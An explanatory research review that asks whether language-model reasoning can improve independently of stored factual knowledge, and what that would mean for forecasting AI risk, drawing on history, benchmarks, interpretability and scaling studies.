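# Can AI reasoning improve independently of factual knowledge, and what would that mean for forecasting risk?

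## What are reasoning and knowledge in an AI model, and why would a forecaster separate them?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Researchers usually distinguish between its factual knowledge, which is what it has stored about the world, such as the capital of Mongolia, and its reasoning, which is its ability to reach an answer by putting steps together, as in an algebra problem. Both have improved greatly since about 2020, but mostly in the same models and at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much either depends on the other. This matters for forecasting when AI models will be able to help with seriously harmful tasks, such as attacking computer networks or making biological weapons, because the two abilities may require different amounts of money, data and computing power.

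### How a model gets its abilities

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is how many it has. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared 93 models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify their parameters.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters slightly after each error. The result is a base model. Developers then train it further, and for the leading models this now includes reasoning training, which is mostly reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training procedure changes the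 parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way typically write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that come before the answer.

Reasoning models generate and compare several possibilities before settling on an answer, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an international expert report. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the same report, says that improvements increasingly come from training done after pretraining. Developers can also use a shortcut called distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A small model can then learn from a large model's worked solutions instead of discovering them by trial and error.

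Three questions show what these stages have to supply.

Li's usual example of pure recall is the year the USTC Hackergame began. This annual hacking contest, run by a Linux user group at a Chinese university, started in 2014. A model can't work out that date from other facts, however long it reasons. Unless the date appeared in the training text and was stored in the parameters, the model has to guess.

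Other questions require only reasoning, such as finding the smallest number above 1 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each of 2, 3, 5 and 7. In its chain of thought, a model might work out that subtracting 1 from the number must give a multiple of all four, that the smallest positive multiple is 210, and that the answer is therefore 211. The model needs to know arithmetic and what the words mean, but it needs no other information about the world.

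Giving the prime factors of the year the Hackergame began takes both knowledge and reasoning. The year was 2014, so the factors are 2, 19 and 53. A model that has wrongly stored 2015 may factor it correctly into 5, 13 and 31 and still give the wrong answer. A model that has the right year but is unreliable at arithmetic fails too. More practice at arithmetic, or more time to check its work, can help the second model, but neither helps the first, because it has the wrong year.

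### Where the border runs

Factual knowledge means stored associations that the model cannot work out from other things it knows. Li makes this exact by defining a fact as an entity, an attribute and a value, where the value does not follow from other facts or from regularities of language. The range of plausible values is usually limited, though. An institution's founding year, for example, probably falls between 1500 and 2025. Picking one year from these roughly 500 candidates takes about 9 bits of information, or nine yes-or-no answers, since 2 to the ninth power is 512. General knowledge may narrow the era, but the model has to store the remaining information.

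Some apparent facts fail this test. Li left out questions about the systematic names of chemical elements because those names follow a rule. Anyone who knows the rule can turn 119 into "ununennium" without having seen the word.

Reasoning means reaching an answer by combining steps (search, deduction, checking, correction) instead of recalling it. Procedural knowledge lies between reasoning and factual knowledge and consists of stored methods, such as how to factor a polynomial. It causes most of the difficulty in this subject, as proof techniques illustrate.

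If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares cannot cover the remaining 62. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, but the missing corners are the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A model might recall this answer because the puzzle is famous and the solution is stored in its parameters. It might have no memory of the puzzle but apply a stored method, colouring the board and counting. Or it might try to place dominoes, fail repeatedly, and come up with the colouring idea itself. The written answers could be identical in all three cases. Changing the puzzle to a ten-by-ten board with a different piece missing would expose a model that had only memorised the answer, but it would not distinguish a model that had stored the method from one that invented it.

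Some evidence suggests that models rely heavily on stored methods. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) estimated which pretraining documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. Within one type of mathematical task, however, the same document often had a similar influence on many questions, and the most influential documents often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code. The three mathematical tasks were simple, so the result is stronger evidence about familiar kinds of problem than about problems for which a model has no ready method.

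Reasoning and knowledge were hard to separate even before language models. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) described a continuum between already knowing a solution and being able to search for it. They pointed out that even a program that has to search may already know how to search. If it doesn't, it must find a method some other way, and this process eventually ends in something stored. If they were right, no model reasons without any knowledge, so "reasoning without knowledge" can only sensibly mean reasoning with few stored facts. A claim that reasoning has improved also leaves open whether the model gained better methods, better control over methods it already had, or both.

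### Three meanings of "independently"

A person who says that reasoning can improve independently of factual knowledge may be making any of three claims.

Some tests score reasoning and knowledge separately, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes scoring AI systems against a well-educated adult. It gives one score for general knowledge, the breadth of a system's factual understanding, and another for on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve novel problems without relying only on previously learned patterns.

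Another claim is that training can improve reasoning while factual knowledge does not increase. The last is that a strong reasoner with few stored facts can accomplish things that matter, good or bad.

Evidence for one of these claims does not settle the others. Reasoning and knowledge could be measured separately and still improve together, as a child's height and shoe size do. Reasoning could also improve while knowledge stayed the same, but be no use on a problem if the model lacked the necessary facts. A strong reasoner might be useful on problems where the user supplies all the facts, even if every known way of producing strong reasoners also taught them many facts.

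Nobody can assume that reasoning and knowledge grow separately in current models. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) notes that a model acquires content and the ability to manipulate it during the same pretraining, and describes knowledge and reasoning as entangled as a result. It proposes a short warm-up on abstract, structured data before the model sees ordinary language, code or mathematics. The warm-up improved the pretraining that followed. But that pretraining still contained all the usual facts, so the experiment shows a way to give reasoning a head start and does not produce a reasoner that lacks knowledge.

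### Older forms of the question

Artificial intelligence researchers argued over a version of the distinction between reasoning and knowledge in the 1950s. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon presented the General Problem Solver, a computer program, at a conference in Paris, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper. The program represented every problem in terms of objects and operators. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves; in logic, they are expressions and rules of inference. The program compared its current object with the goal object, picked out the most important difference, and looked for an operator that reduced that kind of difference. If the operator could not yet be applied, the program set a new goal of making it applicable.

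The three men illustrated this "means-ends analysis" with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the parent's current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can change, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

The inventors of the General Problem Solver called it general because its problem-solving methods were separate from any subject matter. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a core that took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and contained nothing about logic or chess. A separate part for symbolic logic took another 2,100 words, and one for the missionaries-and-cannibals river-crossing puzzle took 900. But the core could solve nothing until somebody added one of these parts. The part for logic included a table of which operators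 affect which differences, along with a ranking of the differences by importance, which a student of logic spends a good while learning. The inventors thought the program could be made to infer the table for itself, but in the version described they supplied it.

Edward Feigenbaum, who built programs to do the work of scientific and medical experts, argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that a program's problem-solving power comes primarily from the specialist knowledge it uses, and only very secondarily from its inference method. One of his examples was PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers worked with a specialist and 100 patient cases to write 55 if-then rules. They reused the inference method from MYCIN, an existing program about infectious diseases, without its medical rules. On 150 further cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist about 90 to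 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly one counted a match.

PUFF supports Feigenbaum's view of usefulness, because a simple, borrowed reasoning method did well once it had the right rules. It is also evidence that reasoning and knowledge can grow separately, because the engineers changed everything the program knew but kept the way it reasoned.

Ten years later Lenat and Feigenbaum turned the argument into a "Knowledge Principle", which says that a system performs at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use. One of their examples is Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 candidate structures for the formula C20H43N. The rules of chemical bonding reduced these to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum, and then some basic chemistry, reduced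 them to a little over a million. Rules for interpreting one more kind of measurement left a single candidate.

However, much of the "knowledge" in these programs was procedural. Feigenbaum said that expert knowledge consists largely of good guesses and good practice, and less of facts and rigour. The Knowledge Principle is therefore poor evidence that a system's capability comes from stored facts in the narrow sense, such as founding years.

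Psychologists have divided human intelligence in a similar way. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reproduces the definitions that Raymond Cattell published in 1943. Fluid ability is a general capacity to perceive relations between things, new or old. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of long-established habits of discrimination in a particular field, which were formed through fluid ability but no longer depend on it. Crystallized ability therefore includes practised skill as well as facts, much as Feigenbaum's "knowledge" did.

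Brown's study of the correspondence indicates that Cattell took over and renamed an idea of Donald Hebb, who had been testing patients after brain surgery. One of them, a man of 30 who had lost part of his right temporal lobe, scored one and a half standard deviations above average on language tests. He scored below average on most of the other tests and failed one completely. But Hebb also thought that a child's abilities mature at about the same rate, so an injury can impair some abilities and spare others even if they all developed together. AI models are hard to interpret for the same reason, because measuring abilities separately does not show whether they develop separately. *A Definition of AGI* takes its separate scores from a later theory that carries Cattell's name.

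### The forecasting problem

Forecasters have only a few quantities they can use to predict when AI models will become dangerous. One is model size, when developers disclose it. Another is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Inside Privacy reports that the largest training runs in 2025 likely exceeded 10^26 FLOP. These quantities are useful guides as long as all the capabilities that matter for risk increase with them.

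Suppose, to take a made-up number, that only models above 500 billion parameters have so far managed some harmful task. A forecaster might conclude that models a tenth of that size, which far more people can afford to run, will be harmless for years. Whether this is right depends on what the smaller models lack. If they lack reasoning, and reasoning training or distillation can add it cheaply, the danger will arrive earlier than forecast and in models that are much harder to keep track of. This could happen, since small models that reason well already exist. If they lack facts, extra reasoning training will do little for them, and size will remain a fair guide to danger.

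It is hard to tell from past models which case holds, because larger models have usually had both more knowledge and better reasoning. The answer may also differ from one danger to another, and it depends partly on whether reasoning training creates new ability or only brings out ability the model already gained in pretraining, which researchers dispute. The answer affects policy as well as forecasts of when dangers will arrive. For example, leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a strong safeguard only if a model that reasons well cannot work out the missing material or look it up.

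Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Five of them come up repeatedly:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students with whole-number answers that a program can check.
- LiveCodeBench is a growing collection of programming-contest problems, dated so that testers can pick ones that appeared after a model's training.
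- GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and most of them take both facts and reasoning.
- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.
- ARC-AGI began as a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, with almost no need for facts about the world.

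## Can the two be told apart in a model's answers and inside its network?

A model may use memory, reasoning, or both to answer a benchmark question correctly. To tell them apart, some researchers design questions or prompts so that the model's answers show how much it relied on stored facts. Others examine its activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text, or alter the network and see which skills get worse.

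### Fast answers and slow answers

The simplest method is to put each question to a model twice. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, told models to reply with a single letter and no explanation, and separately told them to think at length before answering. They took accuracy in the fast condition as the measure of knowledge, and the difference as the measure of reasoning:

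reasoning gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy

Thinking can also do harm, so they divided the gain into corrections, where thinking puts a wrong answer right, and "overthinking", where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one:

reasoning gain = (correction rate × share wrong when fast) − (overthinking rate × share right when fast)

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 7B got 67.8 percent of the questions right without thinking first. When it thought before answering, it corrected 36.5 percent of its mistakes, which added 11.8 points, but changed 11.4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, which took away 7.7. The net gain was about 4 points.

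The effect of thinking varied widely by field. Averaged over 15 models, it added 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It made almost no difference in biology and medicine (0.5), and it lowered scores by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. Yang and colleagues say this is because thinking cannot supply a missing fact, while a longer answer leaves more room for error.

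The ranking of fields is believable, since mathematics was among the top three for every model. It is more doubtful that fast accuracy measures only knowledge and the gain only reasoning. A model that answers at once can still do simple arithmetic, so fast accuracy includes some reasoning. Writing at length may also help a model recall things, so the gain may include some knowledge.

The gain also depends on how much a model gets right to begin with, so a smaller gain does not necessarily mean worse reasoning. Meta's LLaMA 70B gained only 1.3 points from thinking, while the smaller LLaMA 8B gained 5.4. Without thinking, the larger model answered 81.1 percent of the questions correctly, against 60.3 percent for the smaller one, so it had half as many mistakes to correct. It corrected them at nearly the same rate (38.1 percent against 40.0) and changed a far smaller share of its right answers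 to wrong ones (7.2 percent against 17.3). Had it started from the smaller model's score and kept those rates, it would have gained about 11 points.

Yang and colleagues conclude that adding parameters improves knowledge more than reasoning. Their subtraction exaggerates this difference, because a model with a high fast score has little room to improve. The two rates are probably better measures of reasoning, although a large model's remaining mistakes are likely to be on harder questions. By those measures, larger models improve mainly by overthinking less. The smallest LLaMA, with 1 billion parameters, changed 52.6 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

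### Taking the facts away, or checking them

Another method is to write questions that need no stored facts. For *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built multiple-choice tasks that involve arithmetic, rearranging lists of words, and logic. In a logic question, the model might read that Alex belongs to one invented category and that everything in that category belongs to another, then have to choose what follows about Alex. The SynthWorlds benchmark extends this idea to whole worlds of renamed people and places.

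Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether an ability learned in one language carries over to others. They trained four models of about 7 billion parameters on the tasks in English and tested them in nine other languages. For each language they took the questions that a model got right in English, found the share that it also got right in the other language, and corrected for guessing:

transfer ratio = (share also right − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

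With four options, chance is 0.25, so a model that correctly answers in Chinese 94 percent of the questions it got right in English has a ratio of 0.92. In seven of the nine languages, the ratio was often above 0.9. The exceptions were mostly languages that a model handled poorly, such as Hebrew and Arabic for LLaMA-2. Versions with further training in Hebrew passed 0.95. Transfer was lower on everyday questions that required the model to recall facts, and it rose as the researchers put more of the facts into the question.

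This is good evidence that models share methods between languages more than they share facts. The tasks needed no facts about the world, but they did need stored methods, such as how to add 11 to 645. The English training had just given the models practice in those methods, so at least part of what carried over was procedural knowledge.

When a question takes both facts and reasoning, a wrong answer could be due to a lack of either. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) therefore pairs each reasoning question about clinical medicine with checks on whether the model knows the relevant facts. One case describes a 68-year-old woman with severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 milligrams of the diabetes drug metformin twice a day. The model has to judge the statement that the treatment should control her blood sugar and protect her kidneys. In the paired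 check, the model has to say whether it is true that this dose is dangerous for someone with kidneys that weak.

Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 0.918 on the checks and 0.25 on the reasoning questions. On questions like the metformin one, which depend on a combination of drug, dose and patient, they averaged 0.04.

This gap may be misleading for several reasons. Jullien and colleagues used only ten examples of each of four kinds of question. In the check, the model is told the danger and has to confirm it, while in the main question it has to think of the danger itself. The check also takes some judgement about whether a fact applies, so it doesn't test knowledge alone.

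The answer key is questionable too. The possible answers are that a statement follows from the case description, contradicts it, or does neither. One template describes how patients did after taking a drug, with no comparison group, and the statement that the drug was effective is marked as a contradiction in the key. But those results are also consistent with a drug that works, so by the study's own definitions the answer should be "neither", and a model that reasoned carefully would be marked wrong. A score of 0.04, far below what guessing would give, could come from consistent disagreement with the key as easily as from an inability to reason.

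In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) had models label each step of an answer as memory or reasoning. Scores improved, and the labels made it easier to see where an answer had gone wrong. But the labels are also text that the model has learned to produce, so a step labeled "reasoning" may still come from memory.

### Signals that come before the answer

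Before a model writes anything, its activations might already contain an answer it has stored, but they should not yet contain one it has to work out. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, the newest attempt to separate the two abilities, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the correct option from the activations at the end of each question.

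In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, was 69 percentage points above the baseline of always choosing the most common answer, but on MathQA, a mathematics test, it was only 11 points above. In the other two models, the probe did little better than the baseline on MathQA or on LogiQA, a logic test. The contrast between knowledge and reasoning tests remained when the researchers swapped the tests' prompts.

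However, SciQ accounts for much of the contrast in Qwen2.5-7B. The probe's advantage in that model was 22 points on BioMixQA, a test of biomedical knowledge, and only slightly less on LogiQA, at 18 points. SciQ may simply be easier, and a probe can hardly find the right answer in a model that doesn't have it, whichever ability the question tests.

Wang and colleagues also found that a signal inside the network can depend on how the questions end. The share of near-zero activations in the lowest layers varied between benchmarks, which could have reflected how much reasoning each one needed, but the differences shrank when the researchers added the same ending, "Answer:", to every question. Knowledge benchmarks and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly before or after this change (p = 0.19 and 0.21).

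Wang and colleagues also compared 16 models on 24 benchmarks, with results similar to those from fast and slow answers. Asking for a chain of thought raised reasoning scores in 14 of the 16 models but did not significantly change knowledge scores. Knowledge scores also rose more steadily with model size than reasoning scores did, though larger models often differ in design and training data too.

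Most of this work uses multiple-choice tests, which is a weakness. When the researchers replaced the right option on SciQ with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply. Part of the original score must have come from recognising the right answer, which is easier than producing it.

### Turning reasoning up and down

Wang and colleagues observed activations without changing them, so they could not show that any signal affects the answers. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did change them. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters some questions that call for reasoning and others that call for recall, and recorded the activations at the end of each question. Then they averaged each group and subtracted:

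reasoning direction = average activation on reasoning questions − average activation on recall questions

The result is a list of numbers as long as the activation itself. A researcher can add a multiple of it, α, while the model works on a new question:

new activation = old activation + α × reasoning direction

A positive α makes the activation more like those on reasoning questions, and a negative α makes it more like those on recall questions.

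This direction, which Hong and colleagues call a linear reasoning feature, separated the two groups across subjects and languages, but the change from one group to the other was gradual. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question needed on a scale from 0 to 1, and questions with higher ratings tended to lie further along the direction (correlation 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B). Programming problems, which require both abilities, lay near the middle.

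Strengthening the feature raised LLaMA3-8B's score on the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 24.2 to 33.5 percent. Weakening it raised the model's score on the recall questions from 41.1 to 48.3 percent. Gains elsewhere were smaller, such as the 0.8 to 4.1 points by which the four models improved on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

In one example, LLaMA3-8B was asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. It wrote out a short derivation and concluded that the speed falls to a quarter. When the researchers weakened the reasoning feature, the model correctly answered that the speed stays the same, because it does not depend on frequency.

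The models learned nothing new between the two attempts, so they must already have had abilities that they weren't using on some questions. The feature therefore seems to affect how a model approaches a question more than what it can do. This is also supported by the finding that weakening the feature hurt performance less on GSM8K than on GSM-Symbolic, which contains the same kinds of problem with changed numbers. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the original problems in training and could fall back on memory.

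Two limits affect what follows for stronger models. The researchers strengthened or weakened the feature depending on the type of question, which they knew in advance but a model in ordinary use would have to work out. They also studied short answers, so it is unclear whether the feature matters in a long chain of thought.

### Lower layers and higher layers

Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that knowledge is located in a network's lower layers, nearer the input, and reasoning in the higher ones. They compared activations under their fast and slow prompts in Qwen 7B and LLaMA 8B, and found that the activations were similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. They infer that both kinds of answer begin with recall in the lower layers, and that slow thinking adds reasoning in the higher ones.

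A simpler explanation is that the highest layers prepare the next piece of text, which is a single letter after the fast prompt and the start of a long discussion after the slow one. The activations in those layers should therefore diverge even if no reasoning takes place.

Other evidence does not fit a clean division either. Hu and colleagues compared the neurons (single units of the network) that LLaMA-2 used for the same question in different languages. The languages shared more neurons on the fact-free tasks than on factual questions, and the difference was greatest in the middle layers (6 to 25). In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited only layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model. These are fairly high layers, yet the edit damaged factual recall and left logical reasoning almost intact.

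### Removing what a model has memorised

Merullo and colleagues chose what to remove based on the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss is sharply curved in a direction if a small change to the parameters in that direction makes it rise steeply, and flat if the change hardly affects it.

For a single memorised passage, the loss curves sharply in certain directions, because a small change to the model's weights in those directions is enough to lose the exact wording. These directions differ between passages, so their curvature mostly averages out over a large amount of text, while directions that matter for many kinds of text remain curved. Directions that are flat on average are therefore a good place to look for memorised material.

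The researchers estimated average curvature for OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data, from about 20 million pieces of text. They split the parameters in the chosen layers into components, each of which links a pattern in the layer's input to a pattern in the error signal at the layer's output. A component's estimated curvature is the product of the strengths of its two patterns. They kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero.

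Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9 percent of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4 percent. Other skills suffered much less:

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
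| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The two rows on factual questions are the best evidence for a separation. The edited model could still find and use a fact in a text, but was worse at recalling one. The drop was largest for rare facts. Accuracy on the names of company chief executives fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. Still, the model kept roughly three quarters or more of its accuracy on the main tests of recall, so the edit did not remove its factual knowledge in general. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

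Arithmetic fell even further than factual recall. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and got the right three numbers (20, 80 and 160), but added them up as 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while on the computer science questions it stayed at about 26 percent.

The model may have stored many sums the way it stores facts, or it may have had a precise method of calculation that depends on rarely used parameters. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell which. In either case, the edit separates widely used parameters from narrowly used ones. This does not match the distinction between reasoning and knowledge, because the edit grouped arithmetic, which is procedural knowledge, with the facts.

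A more direct test is to remove chosen facts and see whether reasoning survives or even improves. Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) tried this in *Digital Metabolism* on the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 15 facts that each paired a city with its country. They trained a probe to read each fact from the activations in layer 20, while training the model to make the probe fail. The training also penalised the model for giving the right country from memory, rewarded it for giving the right country when the text supplied it, and kept its other output close to the original model's.

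The model's recall of the 15 facts fell from 100 percent to zero, but it still answered every question when the text contained the answer. The probe's accuracy fell from 93.3 percent to 6.7 percent, which is chance level (one in fifteen). The facts could still be present in some form that a linear probe cannot detect.

The evidence about logic is much thinner. It consists of two sample answers to GSM8K problems, in which the altered model set out its work under headings such as "Step 1". The original model had also solved both problems, and Peng and colleagues report no GSM8K accuracy for either model. They acknowledge that the headings may be a side effect of the training.

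Their preferred explanation is that forgetting freed capacity for logic, which is hard to believe for so few facts. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so the 15 pairs contain under 120 bits, a tiny amount for a model with half a billion parameters. They also measured whether training on recall pulls the parameters in the same direction as training on answering from a supplied text. The two directions were nearly unrelated, with a similarity of 0.11 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the comparison was not made for mathematics.

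### Would separate parts mean separate abilities?

A signal can distinguish reasoning from recall even if the two are not separate abilities. A brain scan might show whether someone is adding up a bill or remembering a holiday, but that would not mean the person could have learned to add without a memory.

Experiments that change the network are better evidence. Neurologists argue that two functions depend on different parts of the brain when they find a double dissociation, in which one injury harms the first function and spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. Experiments on language models show a similar pattern. Removing flat components harms recall and spares logic, while weakening the reasoning feature harms performance on altered word problems and can improve recall. But the two results come from different methods and tests, and weakening the feature may only stop a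 model from using an ability it still has.

Even a perfect double dissociation would reveal little about how the abilities developed. OLMo-2 learned logic and the names of chief executives from the same text, and the researchers removed components only after training. The same problem applies to Hebb's brain-surgery patients. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether developers could train smaller models that specialise in reasoning.

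None of the networks that these researchers examined from the inside had more than 9 billion parameters, while the largest model in Li's comparison was more than 100 times that size. Larger networks might separate facts from methods more than small ones do, or might combine them in ways that small ones cannot.

Benchmark scores from many models can show whether reasoning and factual knowledge usually rise together, but researchers have to vary the training to find out whether reasoning can grow without factual knowledge. They could test a model's recall before and after reasoning training. A stricter experiment would train two models from scratch on equal amounts of text, with most names, dates and places removed from one model's text, and compare how well they reason.

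## Does reasoning need as many parameters as factual knowledge?

Every fact a model stores takes up some of its capacity, so a small model cannot store as many facts as a large one. The small model might still reason as well as the large one, because a model can store a method for solving equations once and use it on any number of them.

### How many facts fit in a model

Li relies on two estimates of how much a language model can store. Allen-Zhu and a co-author estimated about 2 bits per parameter using made-up facts, and Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 using a different method.

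At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters can hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 1,350 megabytes. A founding year takes about 9 bits, so even the lower figure is enough for more than 600 million of them, ignoring the bits needed to link each year to the right institution.

These figures are upper limits, and real models store much less. The 2-bit estimate assumes ideal training, in which each fact appears many times, but most facts appear rarely in ordinary text. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The same parameters also have to store vocabulary, grammar and methods.

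Methods can be much more compact than facts. There are about 40 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and each product takes up to 27 bits, so a model that memorised every product would need about 1.1 billion bits, nearly a fifth of the 6 billion. The rules of long multiplication fit on a page and work for longer numbers too. This is a reason to expect reasoning to need less space than factual knowledge, but it doesn't show that language models store their methods this efficiently. Merullo and colleagues' experiment didn't settle whether models memorise many sums individually.

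### Larger models recall rarer facts

Li measured recall with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The questions were sorted by testing them on six models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if a model with 32 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 7.6 billion did not. The seventh tier was for questions that none of the six models answered correctly. Many questions asked for founding years. Others named a computer scientist and asked for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

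Across 93 open-weight models, the average score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size:

accuracy = constant + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters)

Each tenfold increase in parameters therefore added about 16 percentage points, and each doubling added almost 5. Size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores. On this trend, a model with 3 billion parameters should score about 37 points below one with 671 billion.

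The pattern makes sense if models learn facts roughly in order of how often they appear in the training text. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few give the year it opened. For the best-known entities in Li's test, models correctly answered 73 percent of questions about names but only 47 percent of questions about years. A larger model can store facts that appeared less often.

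Part of the relationship is built into the test, though, because Li assigned questions to tiers according to which larger models answered them and which smaller ones did not, and dropped the roughly 15 percent of candidate questions whose results did not follow that order. Li checked the line by leaving out one model at a time, but this does not correct for how the questions were selected. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Li did not help choose, is better evidence. Size accounted for 90 percent of the variation there too, although only ten models had published scores.

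Li also ran the calculation backwards to estimate parameter counts that developers keep secret. The 90 percent error band on these estimates is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so for an estimate of 1 trillion parameters, it runs from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion.

These size estimates also depend heavily on how the answers are scored. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) re-examined the first version of Li's study, from April 2026. They removed about 9 percent of the questions as ambiguous or wrong and stopped rounding negative tier scores up to zero. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li then revised the scoring, and the estimate is now 4.7 trillion. Forecasters can use the general trend, but they shouldn't use it to infer the undisclosed size of any one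 model.

### Which parameters count

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, so they have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active at once. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 256 experts per layer, which uses 6 for each piece of text, along with 2 that are always active. The model has 276 billion parameters in total, but only 12 billion are active at once. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number largely determines how much computation it needs for each word.

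For the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's sample, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in recall, and active parameters for only 41 percent. This is what one would expect if facts are spread across all the experts, including those a given question does not use.

Sturb and LawrenceC think the contrast between total and active parameters looks larger than it is. Most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and that narrow range makes it hard for active parameters to explain much. They compared how well the two numbers predicted the size of a model left out of the calculation. The typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones, so total size is still the better guide to knowledge, but by a much smaller margin.

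### Reasoning has become more compact, and recall has not

Small models have improved rapidly on standard benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues (2024) summed this up in what they called the Densing Law, which Sturb and LawrenceC describe. It concerns a model's capability density:

capability density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues estimated from 29 open base models that the highest density doubles about every 3.3 months. Li uses 3.5 months. At that rate, developers could match a given score a year later with a model about one eleventh the size.

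Li tested whether this also happens with facts, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. In this sample, models twice the size scored about 4.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. If the law applied to recall, scores at a given size should therefore rise by 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or 1.29 points a month. They actually rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.33.

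This is the best-supported result in the study. Sturb and LawrenceC, who criticized much of the rest of the study, refitted the first version of the data using both scoring methods and allowing for differences between developers and between model families. In every fit, the trend was within 0.4 points per month of zero. They add that Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover recall of rare facts.

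Scores on other benchmarks generally rose faster the more reasoning the benchmark needs. At a fixed model size, they rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA-Diamond, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, 0.6 on MMLU and only 0.03 on SimpleQA.

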